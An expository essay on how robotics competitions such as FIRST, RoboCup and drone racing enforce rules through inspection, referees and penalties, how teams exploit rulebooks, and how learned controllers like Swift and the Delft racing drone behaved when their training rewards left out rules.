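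## Inspection, referees and the price of breaking a rule

Where no hardware enforces a limit, organisers need people to spot violations and need penalties to deter teams from committing them. In FIRST competitions, inspectors examine a robot before it plays, and referees watch it during matches.

### What inspectors can measure

A robot must pass a full inspection before its first qualification match, one of the matches that decide the ranking. At each event, a lead robot inspector makes the final decision on whether a part or a whole robot is legal, and inspectors may examine a robot again at any time. They weigh the robot on a scale and measure its perimeter by pulling a piece of string taut around the frame. The perimeter may be at most 110 inches (2.79 metres). FIRST also restricts motors, batteries and other energy sources to a defined set of parts, partly so that inspectors can check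 them quickly.

Teams may bring up to 150 pounds (68 kg) of robot and alternative mechanisms to inspection, but the robot may weigh no more than 115 pounds in a match. They can swap the inspected mechanisms between matches. Before the playoffs, staff weigh every robot again to find unreported changes. A team whose robot plays without passing inspection gets a red card, which cancels its result for that match.

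A robot's weight does not depend on who reads the scale or what the team intended. But an inspection shows only what the robot was like at the time, and some properties are easier to change than others. In 2026, for example, a robot may not extend more than 12 inches (30 cm) beyond its frame, and the team may enforce this limit with hardware or software. A steel stop will usually still be there in the next match, but an inspector who watches a software limit work has tested only one version of the program, and FIRST exempts most code changes from re-inspection.

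Some organisers check less and trust the teams more. In the FIRST Tech Challenge, inspectors need not check every rule, according to FIRST's *Team Update 10* (2026), but teams must still follow all of them. The REC Foundation runs a drone competition for students in which inspectors ask teams whether their drones comply, and a student signs a checklist. Its *Mission 2026 Time Warp Competition Manual* (2025) allows only three commercial models and forbids teams to modify them, so inspectors have far fewer possible violations to look for.

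### What referees have to judge

Referees have to judge during the match whether a driver rams an opponent or traps it against a wall, because no measurement beforehand can predict this. FIRST describes its game rules as "called as perceived by a REFEREE". The head referee's rulings are final, and video cannot overturn them.

Some rules depend on how long something lasts. FIRST uses "momentary" for less than about three seconds and "continuous" for more than about ten, and has no word for anything in between. Referees are not supposed to count seconds for these terms, although they do count when one robot pins another.

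The REC Foundation also leaves close calls to the head referee, because its drone competition has no video replay, no sensors that could settle a score and no time for a long conference between matches. When a rule leaves a decision to the head referee, the rule-writers treat the call made at that moment as the right one, even if it is controversial and regardless of what they would have decided themselves. Whether a team is penalized for breaking a rule therefore depends on what one person can see from the edge of the field.

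FIRST changed two rules during the 2026 season because enforcing them was too much work for its referees. One had forbidden a robot to reach out and make contact inside an opponent's frame. Robots collecting balls touched one another so often that referees had to watch every encounter for the slightest illegal contact. FIRST's *Team Update 19* (2026) narrowed the rule to contact that damages an opponent or stops part of it from working. Unlike a touch, damage can still be visible after the match, so the head referee may examine the robot and cancel the penalty if it is undamaged. But a robot can now swing an arm into an opponent without penalty if it happens to break nothing.

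The other change concerned the centre line in the autonomous period, which robots could originally cross as long as they touched no opponent on the other side. According to FIRST's *Team Update 22* (2026), some robots crossed deliberately to obstruct their opponents, while others were collecting balls more or less carefully, had programming faults or slid across on top of the balls. Referees could not reliably tell these cases apart. For the championship, FIRST made it a major foul to cross the line completely, with another major foul for each contact. This was easier to enforce, but it penalised harmless crossings, and some teams had to rewrite their autonomous programs shortly before the season's most important event.

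### The penalty scale

FIRST has several penalties, and how much each one hurts depends on the team's situation.

| Penalty | Effect | When it costs little |
|---|---|---|
| Minor foul | Opponents get 5 points | The match is not close |
| Major foul | Opponents get 15 points | The match is not close |
| Disabling | The robot switches off for the rest of the match | The match is nearly over |
| Yellow card | A warning; a second one becomes a red card | The team has no more matches in that stage |
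| Red card | The team gets no match points or ranking points | The team would have got none anyway |

In the playoffs a card applies to the whole alliance, so one team's red card also costs its partners the match.

### When breaking a rule pays

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed a model of crime in which people commit an offence if they expect to be better off for it. Suppose a violation gains a team *g* points, referees notice it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *f* points. A team that cares only about its expected points will break the rule if

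*g* > *pf*.

The same arithmetic applies when engineers subtract a penalty from a learned controller's reward. A FIRST match adds penalty points to the opponents' score instead of deducting them from the offender's, but the margin between the two sides changes by the same amount.

Suppose a robot can't climb the tower within the size limits but could reach the top level, worth 30 points, by extending too far. Extending too far is a major foul that gives away 15 points, so the team still comes out 15 points ahead even if the referees catch it every time. Better refereeing would not remove the incentive, because the penalty is smaller than the gain.

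If the illegal extension is worth only 10 points, it raises the team's expected score when 10 > 15*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, so *p* must be below two thirds. On average, the team gains 2.5 points if the chance of detection is 50% and loses 3.5 if it is 90%.

In this simple version of Becker's model, an organiser can deter violations equally well by doubling the fine or by doubling the chance of detection. Doubling the fine is cheaper, but it also doubles the points a team loses when a referee penalises it by mistake. If referees notice only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 60 points to deter the 30-point climb, and a wrongly penalised team would probably lose the match.

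FIRST does not rely on the foul alone, which the calculation shows would not be enough. The version of its *2026 Game Manual* (2026) published at the start of the season already named deliberate over-extension to climb the tower as conduct that could bring a yellow or red card under the catch-all rule, G211.

FIRST set a higher penalty for contact with a robot on its own tower. If a robot touches a climbing opponent in the last 30 seconds, the opponents get 15 points for the foul and, if the climber was off the ground, the 30 points for the top level. Interfering with a climber off the ground therefore gives the opponents 45 points, when it could have prevented them from scoring at most 30.

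### Gains that a foul does not take away

Teams in the qualification matches compete for ranking points. A win earns three and a tie earns one, and an alliance can earn up to three more by reaching certain targets, such as scoring 50 tower points in a match. A foul adds to the opponents' score but does not reduce the offenders' tower points.

Suppose two robots in an alliance have climbed to the middle level, for 40 points, and the third can reach the lowest level only by extending illegally. The climb is worth 10 points and the foul carries a 15-point penalty, for a net loss of five. But the climb also brings the alliance to 50 tower points and earns it a ranking point it would otherwise have missed. If the alliance was already winning or losing by a wide margin, the five points don't change the result, so the violation is worth committing even when detection is certain, unless the referee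 also gives a card.

Two opposing alliances could even help each other by breaking a rule. FIRST's *Team Update 03* (2023) prohibited opponents from agreeing to do this so that each side would gain a ranking point. The 2026 rules give the example of two climbing robots that touch each other on purpose so that both alliances get the compensation for interference. The penalty is a yellow card and the loss of the bonus ranking points, which removes the whole gain.

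### Penalties that grow or end the match

A single foul does little to deter a violation that keeps benefiting the offenders. If two robots together block their opponents from a major part of the game, FIRST calls a major foul immediately and another for every three seconds the blocking continues. After 15 seconds this comes to six fouls, or 90 points.

In the 2026 game, each ball scored in an active hub earns one point, and each alliance's hub is active for 110 seconds of the match. At that year's championship, an alliance needed 500 balls to earn the highest scoring bonus, an average of about 4.5 a second. Blocking all scoring by such a very good alliance for 15 seconds would deny it about 68 points, which is less than the 90-point penalty. In 2024, FIRST repeated such fouls only every five seconds, which made four in 15 seconds. At 15 points each, those would total 60 points, less than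 the blockade would deny the other alliance. Alliances tend to shoot in bursts, however, so a well-timed blockade might be worth more than even the 2026 penalty.

FIRST disables an unsafe robot, and the team may have to repair it before it can play again. Fouls would be a bad way to deal with physical danger, because a team that was far enough ahead could keep endangering people and still win. Disabling the robot ends the danger whatever the team stood to gain, provided someone notices in time and the stop command works. In the FIRST Tech Challenge, a referee who disables a robot for breaking a rule may first have the team drive it to a neutral spot, presumably so it doesn't block the field.

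A red card takes away the whole result, but a team can't lose more ranking points in a match than it would have earned. Suppose a team expects *R* ranking points if it plays fairly and *R* + *g* if it cheats and gets away with it. If the chance of a red card is *p*, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*)(*R* + *g*) > *R*, or *p* < *g*/(*R* + *g*).

A team that expects three ranking points and could gain a fourth by cheating raises its expected points only if the chance of a red card is below a quarter. A team that expects none has no points to lose in that match, so cheating raises its expected points unless a red card is certain. The remaining deterrent is the effect on later matches, since a team with a red card carries a yellow card into them.

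A yellow card deters a team only through its effect on later matches, so it would not deter one at the end of the qualification matches or in a final. Late in the 2026 season, FIRST warned that a deliberate violation that normally brings only a yellow card would probably bring a red card if it happened in what might be an alliance's last match.

This problem is more dangerous in drone racing. A pilot disqualified for a false start cannot be penalized further in that race, but the drone may still be flying at high speed among the others. FIRST can order a robot to switch off over the network, but drone racing judges have to order the pilot to stop, and they need a further penalty to enforce that order. Under the rules of the FAI (2026), a pilot who fails to stop may therefore be disqualified from the whole event. The FAI also allows disqualification from the event for exceeding the 25-milliwatt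 limit on a drone's video transmitter, since too strong a signal could interfere with the video another pilot is using to fly.

### Accidents and deliberate violations

A penalty large enough to deter cheating may be unfair to a team whose robot simply broke. The REC Foundation's drone rules address this by making only the punishment depend on intent. A drone that breaks one of these rules, accidentally or not, may not fly until a head referee clears it. If the team broke the rule knowingly to gain an advantage, the referee should also disqualify it from the match and report it to the organisers, who may exclude it from the event.

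Referees can't easily establish a team's intent, so some rules base the penalty on what the violation achieved. Under FIRST's *2023 FRC Game Manual*, a robot that extended too far committed an ordinary foul. The team received a more serious foul if the extension scored a game piece, and a red card if it blocked all access to a part of the field.

However, judging violations by their results can punish bad luck. In a question to the rules committee of the VEX V5 Robotics Competition, another contest for students, an event organiser described a match in which an opponent knocked a robot's mechanism partly loose, so that it stuck out beyond the size limit. According to VEX's *Horizontal expansion* (2025), this gave the robot no advantage and made it perform worse, but its alliance won, and the referee disqualified the alliance for a repeated violation. This is one organiser's account, but it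 shows how a team can lose a match because of damage its opponent caused.

For its 2026–27 season, the FIRST Tech Challenge went back to judging intent. It introduced the term "strategic" for actions that aim at a competitive advantage, including reckless ones with foreseeable consequences. Under many rules, an accidental violation now brings only a verbal warning, while a strategic one brings a major foul and a yellow card. FIRST prefers this to writing detailed rules for every situation a volunteer might meet.

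It also describes how referees might recognise a strategic violation. A robot in this game may hold at most four game pieces, and one that repeatedly picks up more will probably count as strategic, even if it has a mechanism that throws out the extras, because the team could have foreseen the problem when it designed the robot. A pattern over a whole match is better evidence than a single incident, but relying on it means that the first few violations may go almost unpunished. FIRST thus moved towards judging intent in one competition a few months after it had moved away from doing so at the centre line in the other.

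### When a fine becomes a price

Becker's model assumes that a penalty changes only the cost of an offence. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children when parents arrived late. For the first four weeks they only counted the late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, less than three US dollars at the time, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four continued without one, for comparison.

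The fine stayed in force for twelve weeks, and the number of late parents at the six centres rose to nearly twice its earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine for the last four weeks of the study, the number did not come down.

Gneezy and Rustichini argue that a penalty can change what people know about their situation. Before the fine, parents could not be sure what would happen if they were often late. After it was introduced, they knew that being late would cost 10 shekels and probably lead to nothing worse. They may also have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teacher.

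FIRST publishes its penalties before the season, so teams know exactly what will happen if they commit a foul. It also asks them to practice Gracious Professionalism, which includes competing hard while treating opponents with respect. If students come to see a penalty as a fair exchange for an advantage, they may feel less bound by that ideal. The day-care study can't show how likely this is, because parents collecting their children are not competing with one another, and the fine was very small.

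Fines do not always backfire this way. When a French city began fining parents who were late to its day-care centres, lateness fell over the first year. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained that the fine was for the trouble lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. FIRST's repeated fouls and red cards resemble the rising fine and the threat of exclusion, but its ordinary fouls are closer to the 10-shekel fine in Haifa, because the penalty is the same however easily a team can absorb it.

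## Designs that exploit the rules and how rulebooks respond

A referee can penalise a team that fouls on purpose to gain an advantage, but a team can also gain an advantage from a design that the rule writers did not foresee and no rule forbids. Such a design may simply be good engineering, but it is a rule exploit if it follows the text of a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Organisers often have to decide which it is mid-season, after the team has built the robot.

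### The robot that took all three goals

In FIRST's 2002 game, two alliances of two robots each competed for balls and three movable goals. Each goal weighed about 130 pounds (59 kg), according to *Zone Zeal* in FIRSTwiki, a community encyclopedia of the competition. Team 254's *2002 Zone Zeal* explains that a goal's position at the end of the match determined which alliance got its points. Controlling the goals therefore mattered more than handling the balls. Team 254 removed its ball mechanism to concentrate on the goals and then won its home regional.

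Team 71, from Hammond, Indiana, built a robot that gripped all three goals at once and lowered itself onto feet covered in file card, a material with short metal bristles for cleaning files. It then walked slowly to its scoring zone with the goals. A robot on rubber wheels can resist a push of roughly its own weight, so two opponents of the same weight should be able to shift it. Metal bristles hook into the carpet and can resist a much stronger push. Opponents could do little once the robot had the goals, and Team 71's alliance won the championship.

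FIRST's *Robot Rules* (2002) allowed robots to push against the carpet and the goals. Teams could not use adhesives or gain traction by damaging the playing surface, and FIRST banned Velcro because it might harm the carpet. No rule banned metal, so a robot could legally grip the carpet with metal bristles as long as they left it intact, even if the bristles made the robot impossible for others to push.

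The next year's rules were stricter. FIRST's *Team Update # 4* (2003) explains that the organisers had drafted rule M17 to protect the field and now also had to deal with anchors, devices that keep a robot from being moved. An anchor could no longer hold a robot in place with metal touching the carpet, and robots could not use metal traction surfaces of any kind on the ramp and platform. A robot standing on metal bristles would have broken the new rule, but the update does not mention Team 71, so the connection to that team is an inference.

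Teams could still anchor themselves without metal. The 2003 field had a barrier across the middle, and a device that straddled it could keep a robot from being pushed underneath. On 3 March, after teams had finished building, FIRST's *Team Update # 20* (2003) warned that officials would probably disallow such devices because they were clearly intended to react with the field. FIRST's January ban covered a material, but this warning depended on a device's purpose, so a team with a straddling arm could no longer tell from the text whether its robot was legal.

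### The robot that scored the same balls again

FIRST's 2010 game was a form of soccer with 12 balls and two alliances of three robots. Alliances earned one point for each ball in the goal and two for lifting a robot onto the tower or platform at the end. Scored balls came back into play near the middle of the field. According to FIRSTwiki's *BREAKAWAY*, Team 469 parked its robot at its alliance's tower and sent the returning balls straight back into the goal, creating a "semi-infinite loop".

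If *n* balls circulate and each takes *τ* seconds to return, the robot scores *n*/*τ* points a second without driving anywhere. Four balls and a 20-second trip would give 12 points a minute. Ordinary play was much slower. In *Winning the 2010 FRC Championship*, a member of a winning team recalls leaving out a lifting mechanism partly because the robot could probably score one or two balls in the last 20 seconds instead.

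Team 469's robot did not defeat the purpose of any rule. FIRST's *The Game* (2010) describes the object as outscoring the opponents by shooting balls into a goal, climbing, or lifting a partner, and the robot was very efficient at putting balls into the goal. It endangered nobody, and opponents could try to keep balls out of the loop. FIRST let the robot compete through to the championship, where its alliance lost in the final.

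The 2026 game also returns scored balls to the field, but this time FIRST acted in advance to stop robots from sending them straight back into the goal. The balls leave the hub through four exits that distribute them at random. Under rule G408, a robot may not catch them, or push them in a preferred direction, until they have touched something else. Another rule allows robots to shoot at their hub only from their own end of the field, but the exits face the middle. FIRST does not say whether it took these measures because of Team 469.

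### The race for the containers

In 2015, robots stacked plastic totes and could put recycling containers on top to score many more points. Four containers stood on a step in the middle of the field, where either alliance could take them as soon as the autonomous period began. Teams built light, fast arms to grab them, and the best did so in a fraction of a second.

The container went to whichever arm reached it first, so a team could always gain by being slightly faster than its rivals. An arm that travels one metre in 0.2 seconds, accelerating evenly, arrives at 10 metres a second (22 miles an hour). A person needs about 0.2 seconds just to react, so nobody could use the E-stop or the A-stop in time. To make an arm this fast, a team would typically store energy in springs, elastic tubing or compressed air before the match and release it all at once. If the arm went off while students were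 setting up the robot, it could hit someone at full speed.

FIRST had dealt with a similar hazard in 2002. Teams could not make their own springs, but they could bend other materials as long as the energy came out no faster than it had gone in. A team could not get around this rule by calling a bent strip of plastic a bracket, because the rule applied to how the strip behaved. The rule did not limit how fast approved springs or latex tubing could release energy. For the container race, a better remedy would have been to give each alliance its own containers, which would have removed the reward for being first.

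Team 71 and Team 469 reduced only their opponents' scores, so FIRST could let them finish the season and then change the rules or the game. FIRST has to respond sooner when a robot could hurt people. Under its manual *The Game* (2006), a head referee who considered a robot's operation or design unsafe could disable the robot, penalize the team ten points and keep an unsafe design off the field until the team had corrected it. The referee did not need to show that the team had exploited anything. The 2026 manual has a similar rule without the ten-point penalty.

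### How large a humanoid's feet may be

RoboCup wants teams to solve the problem of balancing on two legs, and a team could avoid much of that problem by giving its robot enormous feet. It would still be walking on two legs, but it would hardly ever fall. In its 2024 rules, the RoboCup Humanoid League therefore required each foot to fit into a rectangle with an area of

*A* = (2.2*H*)²/32,

where *H* is the height of the robot's centre of mass. The long side must be between 1.2 and 3.5 times the short side. If the centre of mass is 30 cm above the ground, the area is 136 square centimetres, enough for a foot of about 14 by 9.5 cm.

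A fixed limit on foot size would have left another way out. A team could have put heavy batteries near the ground, which makes any object harder to tip over. The formula removes this advantage. Suppose the ankle is in the middle of the foot and the long side is *r* times the short side. Standing on one foot, the robot can lean forward by an angle *α* before its centre of mass passes its toes, where

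tan *α* = ½√(*rA*)/*H* ≈ 0.19√*r*.

Lowering the centre of mass doesn't change the angle at which the robot tips, because the feet have to shrink in proportion to its height, *H*. The limits on *r*, the ratio of foot length to width, restrict long, narrow feet. At *r* = 1.2, the robot can lean about 12 degrees forward and 10 degrees sideways. At *r* = 3.5, it can lean 20 degrees forward but only 6 degrees sideways.

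The league does not name any robot that prompted these limits. It sets similar numerical limits for the legs, arms, head and overall width. It also requires all the robot's actions to be "kinematically equivalent to humanoid motions", meaning movements that a human body could make, and someone has to judge whether a robot complies.

### Exact wording and a catch-all rule

FIRST tells teams that the text of its 2026 manual means "exactly, and only, what it says". It tells them not to guess at the intent behind a rule or assume that last year's rules still apply, and says that the manual has no hidden requirements.

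Rule G211 is in tension with this promise. It prohibits "egregious behavior beyond what is listed in the rules" and lets the head referee give a yellow or red card for it. A team that has read the whole manual therefore still doesn't know everything a referee may punish, although the rule doesn't strictly contradict the promise, because the ban on unlisted behaviour is itself part of the text.

FIRST narrows the uncertainty with a list of twelve examples. Some concern physical safety, such as jumping over the guardrail or reaching into the field to grab a robot during a match. Others concern the score, such as setting off the scoring sensors. One example covers the three seconds at the end of the match when the robots no longer have power but the field is still assessing the score. A team could have an arm spring out beyond the size limit then and earn points on the tower, or let its robot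 coast into an opponent that is climbing. FIRST has to forbid these actions because disabling the motors doesn't prevent them.

The manual also contains several narrower clauses against teams that might abuse an exception or a definition.

| Rule | What FIRST allows | How a team might abuse it | FIRST's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G413 | Extending too far because of visible damage | Design a part to "break" | No exemption, and probably a violation of G211 |
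| G413 | Extending too far for a moment, without strategic benefit | Build an arm that briefly sticks out on both sides as it swings across the robot | Major foul if the team benefits |
| G408 | One foul for each instance of catching balls, however many | Keep the balls flowing so that they all count as one instance | Probably a violation of G211, soon leading to a red card |
| I101 | Help from other teams in building a robot | Accept a nearly complete mechanism and add a small piece | An appeal to the team's honesty |
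| I105 | A new inspection after changes | Keep swapping mechanisms that together exceed the weight limit | The team must choose one configuration |

The clause in G408 addresses a weakness in how referees count fouls. A robot that sits under the hub could collect many balls in one unbroken stream and receive only a single minor foul. FIRST warned teams against exploiting the definition of an instance "of any rule" rather than trying to improve the definition. The warning appears in a note about catching balls, but it applies to every foul in the manual.

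I105 deals with an older problem. In 2002, a team could play with any selection of the mechanisms it had shown to inspectors, so it could in effect bring parts for several robots. Early in the 2003 season, after receiving what it called a "plethora" of questions, FIRST required all of a team's mechanisms together to stay within one cost limit and use one control system and one kit's supply of motors. In 2026, a team could still try to get around the 150-pound limit at inspection by having one mechanism inspected, playing a match, swapping it for another and returning for a new inspection.

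FIRST gives the example of a robot with two alternative mechanisms that weigh 175 pounds in all. The team plays with mechanism A, then B, then A again, passing inspection each time. When it asks to go back to B, the lead inspector becomes suspicious and talks to the students, who admit what they are doing. They must then choose A or B for the rest of the event. A team is allowed to return to A because B has broken, but the sequence of changes would look much the same, so the inspector has to find out why the team made them.

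I101 depends even more on trust. A team must build its robot's major mechanisms itself, but FIRST sets no threshold for how much of the work the team must do, and expects an honest assessment. The rule's warning about loopholes appears in a blue box, which the manual uses for explanations and advice, and FIRST states that these boxes do not carry the weight of the rules. A team could therefore cite the promise of exact wording to argue that the warning adds nothing to the rule. FIRST could still rely on G211, which is a full rule.

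Unless the rules prevent it, a team can exploit any automatic penalty by forcing an opponent to commit the foul. For example, a robot might push an opponent under the hub so that balls fall into the opponent's robot, which violates G408. G210 prohibits this when it is clearly deliberate and not part of normal play. The targeted alliance gets no penalty, and the team that forced the violation gets a major foul.

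### Questions, updates and the centre line

FIRST corrects its rules during the season through team updates. In 2026, these updates came out every Tuesday and Friday until shortly before the first events, and weekly after that. They show additions in yellow and strike through deletions.

Many rule changes begin with a question submitted to FIRST's official online system, where teams can also search earlier answers. Referees and inspectors can use the system too. FIRST will explain whether an action fits a defined term, but it won't review a robot's design, rule on a vague situation or reconsider a referee's decision. The answers do not override the manual, and the officials at each event make the final decisions.

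A team with an unusual design therefore can't get a binding decision before building it. Even a general question may give the idea away to rivals or lead FIRST to ban it, so a team that has found a gap has good reason to keep quiet and hope that the inspectors agree with its reading. RoboCup's *Middle Size Robot League Rules and Regulations for 2016* (2015) tried to counter this by asking teams not to search for gaps or inconsistencies, and to report any they found to the technical committee. The preamble, where this request appears, sets no reward for reporting a gap and no penalty for using one.

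FIRST's *Team Update 07* (2026) is typical of these corrections. FIRST published the one-page update on 3 February, 24 days after revealing the game. Part of it concerns which devices may share a fuse with the robot's controller or radio. It also revises the examples under G211, where item H now covers a robot that intentionally crosses the centre line in the autonomous period and contacts an opponent to interfere with its autonomous play.

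The 15-point foul for contact beyond the line was a weak deterrent, because ruining an opponent's whole autonomous program might be worth more than 15 points. Item H added the threat of a card. To apply it, a referee had to decide that the team meant both to cross the line and to interfere. But the robot was following a program the students had written before the match, so the best evidence of their intent was in code that referees did not read. Item H also did not cover a robot that blocked an opponent's path without touching it.

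Within one season, FIRST regulated the same behaviour by contact, then by purpose, and finally by position, when it banned every complete crossing.

### The spirit of the rule

The FIRST Tech Challenge, which now bases many penalties on intent, has also changed how it wants teams to read its rules. In its 2025–26 manual, FIRST still told teams that the text means exactly and only what it says. For the 2026–27 season, FIRST (2026) dropped that sentence and asked volunteers to make good-faith judgements based on the "spirit of the rule". It explained that the old approach had put a growing burden on volunteers and made the competition harder for beginners to enter.

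FIRST gives an example of how the change affects referees. They used to watch for any robot that entered the zone around an opponent's gate. Now they are to watch for a team that strategically blocks its opponents from reaching the gate. A robot that briefly strays into the zone is no longer a concern, but referees have to judge whether a team is blocking as a strategy.

FIRST added a Competition Integrity Contract, in which every team certifies that it will never intentionally violate the spirit of a rule or seek an advantage through "loopholes". Teams must follow a rule's intent when its wording is ambiguous, and obey even the rules that nobody checks. Students who suspect another team of cheating are to tell the event staff politely and let them investigate. Serious violations can lead to disqualification, suspension or permanent removal from the programme.

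Under the contract, a team can no longer justify a design simply by showing that the wording permits it. But the manual still gives the specific wording of a rule precedence over the explanatory boxes, where FIRST gives its reasons for many rules. FIRST also still refuses to review designs in advance. A conscientious team with a borderline design must therefore work out the intent itself, and may learn at an event that the head referee disagrees. The season began in September 2026, so it is too early to know how often this will happen.

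In *The Robot*, part of its 2004 manual, FIRST asked teams to use "technical common sense" instead of "lawyer interpretation" and to try to understand the reasoning behind each rule. Two years earlier, it had banned hard materials in bumpers and defined "hard" by common sense, so a material was acceptable if you could punch it without hurting your hand. The 2002 bumper rule took up half a page, while the bumper rules in the 2026 manual fill about seven pages, partly because bumpers are now compulsory.

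### The case for text and the case for purpose

The best argument for exact wording is that teams need to know the rules before they build. Students spend weeks and a good deal of money on a robot, and hearing a referee's view of the spirit of a rule afterward is of little use to them. Exact wording also helps different officials reach the same decision. FIRST planned 196 regional and district events for 2026, each with its own head referee. If each referee independently had a 70% chance of accepting a borderline design, a team attending two events would have a 42% chance of getting contradictory decisions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If clearer wording raised the chance of acceptance to 98%, the chance of contradictory decisions would fall to about 4%.

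No rulebook can list every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that such doubts are unavoidable because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and often haven't settled what they want in a case until it comes up.

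This second reason is also a problem for appeals to purpose. Before 2003, FIRST had decided that it did not want damaged carpets, but it had perhaps never decided whether it minded a robot that was impossible to push, and Team 71 could not have worked out the answer from the purpose of the carpet rule. An appeal to purpose works well when the purpose is obvious, as with a rule about flying parts. Otherwise, the referee has to make a new decision, and the team learns of it only afterwards.

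Even exactly worded rules depend on teams acting in good faith. The 2026 rule on how far robots may extend has four exceptions and a set of worked examples, and FIRST still had to warn teams against designing parts to fit the exceptions. Each addition gives a determined team more text to search for gaps. In a message in the 2026 manual, winners of FIRST's mentoring award write that they prefer "an understandable game with simpler rules" to penalties for almost every scenario.

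*Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, offers a way to choose between the two. In Kaplow's terms, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the law-maker settles its content in advance. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides after the event which speeds are excessive. A rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply each time, so a rule is the better choice for behaviour that comes up often, and a standard for behaviour that is rare or varies a great deal.

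A simplified version of this argument shows what it means for a competition. Let *W* be the extra time it takes to write a precise rule, *L* the extra time teams spend reading it, and *d* the time it saves in each dispute. The rule saves time overall if the number of disputes, *n*, satisfies

*n* > (*W* + *L*)/*d*.

Suppose a precise rule takes FIRST's staff 40 hours to write and each of 3,700 teams one minute to read, and saves five minutes per dispute. The rule is worth writing if it settles more than 1,220 disputes in a season, or about six at each event. Disputes over robots crossing the centre line might well reach that number. Disputes over robots that coast into a climbing opponent after the final buzzer probably would not, and FIRST can reasonably leave those to G211.

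The calculation counts only time, but mistakes matter too. A precise rule will sometimes punish a harmless robot, and a referee applying a standard will sometimes misjudge a team's intentions. For dangerous designs, the worst mistake is to let the robot play because no rule describes it. Many such designs will appear only once, so they would never justify a precise rule. FIRST therefore writes detailed limits for known hazards, such as stored energy and high voltage, and lets officials disable any other robot whose "operation or design is dangerous or unsafe".

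## What learned controllers have done in competition

Team 71 and Team 469 chose their designs knowing what the rulebook allowed. A training procedure also searches for whatever scores well, but it responds only to the rules that engineers put into the simulator or the reward. Drone races, simulated air combat, a racing game and robot soccer give some idea of what happens when a rule is left out.

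### Swift

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, explain that its controller learned in simulation from a reward with four parts:

*r* = progress + view + smoothness − crash.

The drone earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in its camera's view and flying smoothly. It lost 5 points for hitting a gate or the ground. Crashing or leaving a set volume of space ended the simulated flight, so the drone could earn nothing more from it. The main training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel and took 50 minutes. The team then used about 50 seconds of data from real flights to make the simulator more realistic, and trained the controller a little longer.

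In each real race, two drones flew three laps through seven gates. A drone could carry on after a crash if it could still fly, and if both crashed out, the one that got farther won. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its 10 losses, four came after it collided with the other drone, four after it hit a gate, and two because it was slower.

Swift's collisions with opponents are easier to explain than its collisions with gates, because its reward didn't account for other drones and it had no information about its opponent's position. It did train with a penalty for hitting gates and still lost four races by hitting them, though ten losses are too few to show how much the penalty helped. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or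 behind.

In a related experiment, another learned controller beat the same three pilots in time trials. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that the controller flew a shorter path than the pilots did and passed closer to the edges of the gates. It could do this because a motion-capture system tracked its position almost exactly. A controller with a less accurate position estimate would need a wider margin, and a reward for progress alone does not encourage one until the controller starts hitting gates.

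### Abu Dhabi in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in a knockout tournament at A2RL's first drone championship. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its controller, a small neural network that sends commands straight to the four motors 500 times a second. Most racing drones have a conventional controller in between, but the team left it out because it behaves unpredictably near the motors' limits.

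The team trained several versions and named each after its best time for two laps, so M17 took about 17 seconds and M23 about 23. The conditions in training differed from those in the hall:

| | M17's training | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Gate opening | 0.45 m, with the drone treated as a point | 1.5 m |
| Permitted area | 94 × 28 m | A hall of 100 × 30 m |
| Other drones | None | One in the knockout, three in the multi-drone race |
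| Motor temperature | Not simulated | Motors can overheat |

In the first two rows, the training was stricter than the race. A simulated drone counted as crashed if it passed 23 cm from the centre of a gate, while the edge of a real gate was 75 cm from the centre. The difference of about 52 cm had to cover half the drone's width and any error in its estimate of its own position.

M17 earned one point for each metre of progress and lost ten for a crash, which also ended the simulated flight. A risky manoeuvre that gains *g* points but adds a probability *p* of crashing therefore raises the expected reward when

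*g* > *p*(10 + *V*),

where *V* is what the drone would have earned in the rest of the flight. This is Becker's condition again, with *V* as part of the fine. At 20 metres a second, M17 made up ten points in half a second, so the penalty by itself was small. Most of the deterrent came from ending the flight.

For slower versions, the team capped the reward for progress, so flying above a certain speed earned nothing extra. This cap only removed the incentive to speed during training, whereas the IGVC's hardware governor makes speeding impossible.

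An early version of the controller unexpectedly switched the drone's motors back and forth between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them. The simulation did not model motor temperature, so nothing in training discouraged this. After seeing the problem on the real drone, the team added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands.

The competition's scoring also favoured risk. In the main event, each team had 15 minutes, and only its fastest run counted. M17 won, although it completed only five of its seven flights at the competition. If each flight independently had that chance of success, a team with three attempts would have a 98% chance of finishing at least one but only a 36% chance of finishing all three. For M23, which completed 38 of 43 flights, the chance of finishing all three would be 69%. An overloaded accelerometer caused both of M17's crashes, and M17 completed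 all three flights it made after the team corrected for this.

Human pilots also crashed. In seven of the knockout heats, three of the five starts by AI drones and four of the nine by human pilots have no recorded time. The Delft drone won the final, although neither drone recorded a time.

All the team's versions completed about 90% of their simulated flights, but the simulator did not accurately reproduce the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. On one flight, electrical interference corrupted three quarters of the camera's pictures. The drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, got through one gate and crashed into the next. Continuing to fly was sensible in a race, because a few good pictures would have been enough to correct its position. A run signal that depended on the camera would have stopped the drone much sooner.

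The clearest case of a missing rule came in the race between four AI drones. The Delft drone started first, caught up with the slower drones to lap them and flew into one, which left it in third place. It could not detect other drones, and its training had never included any.

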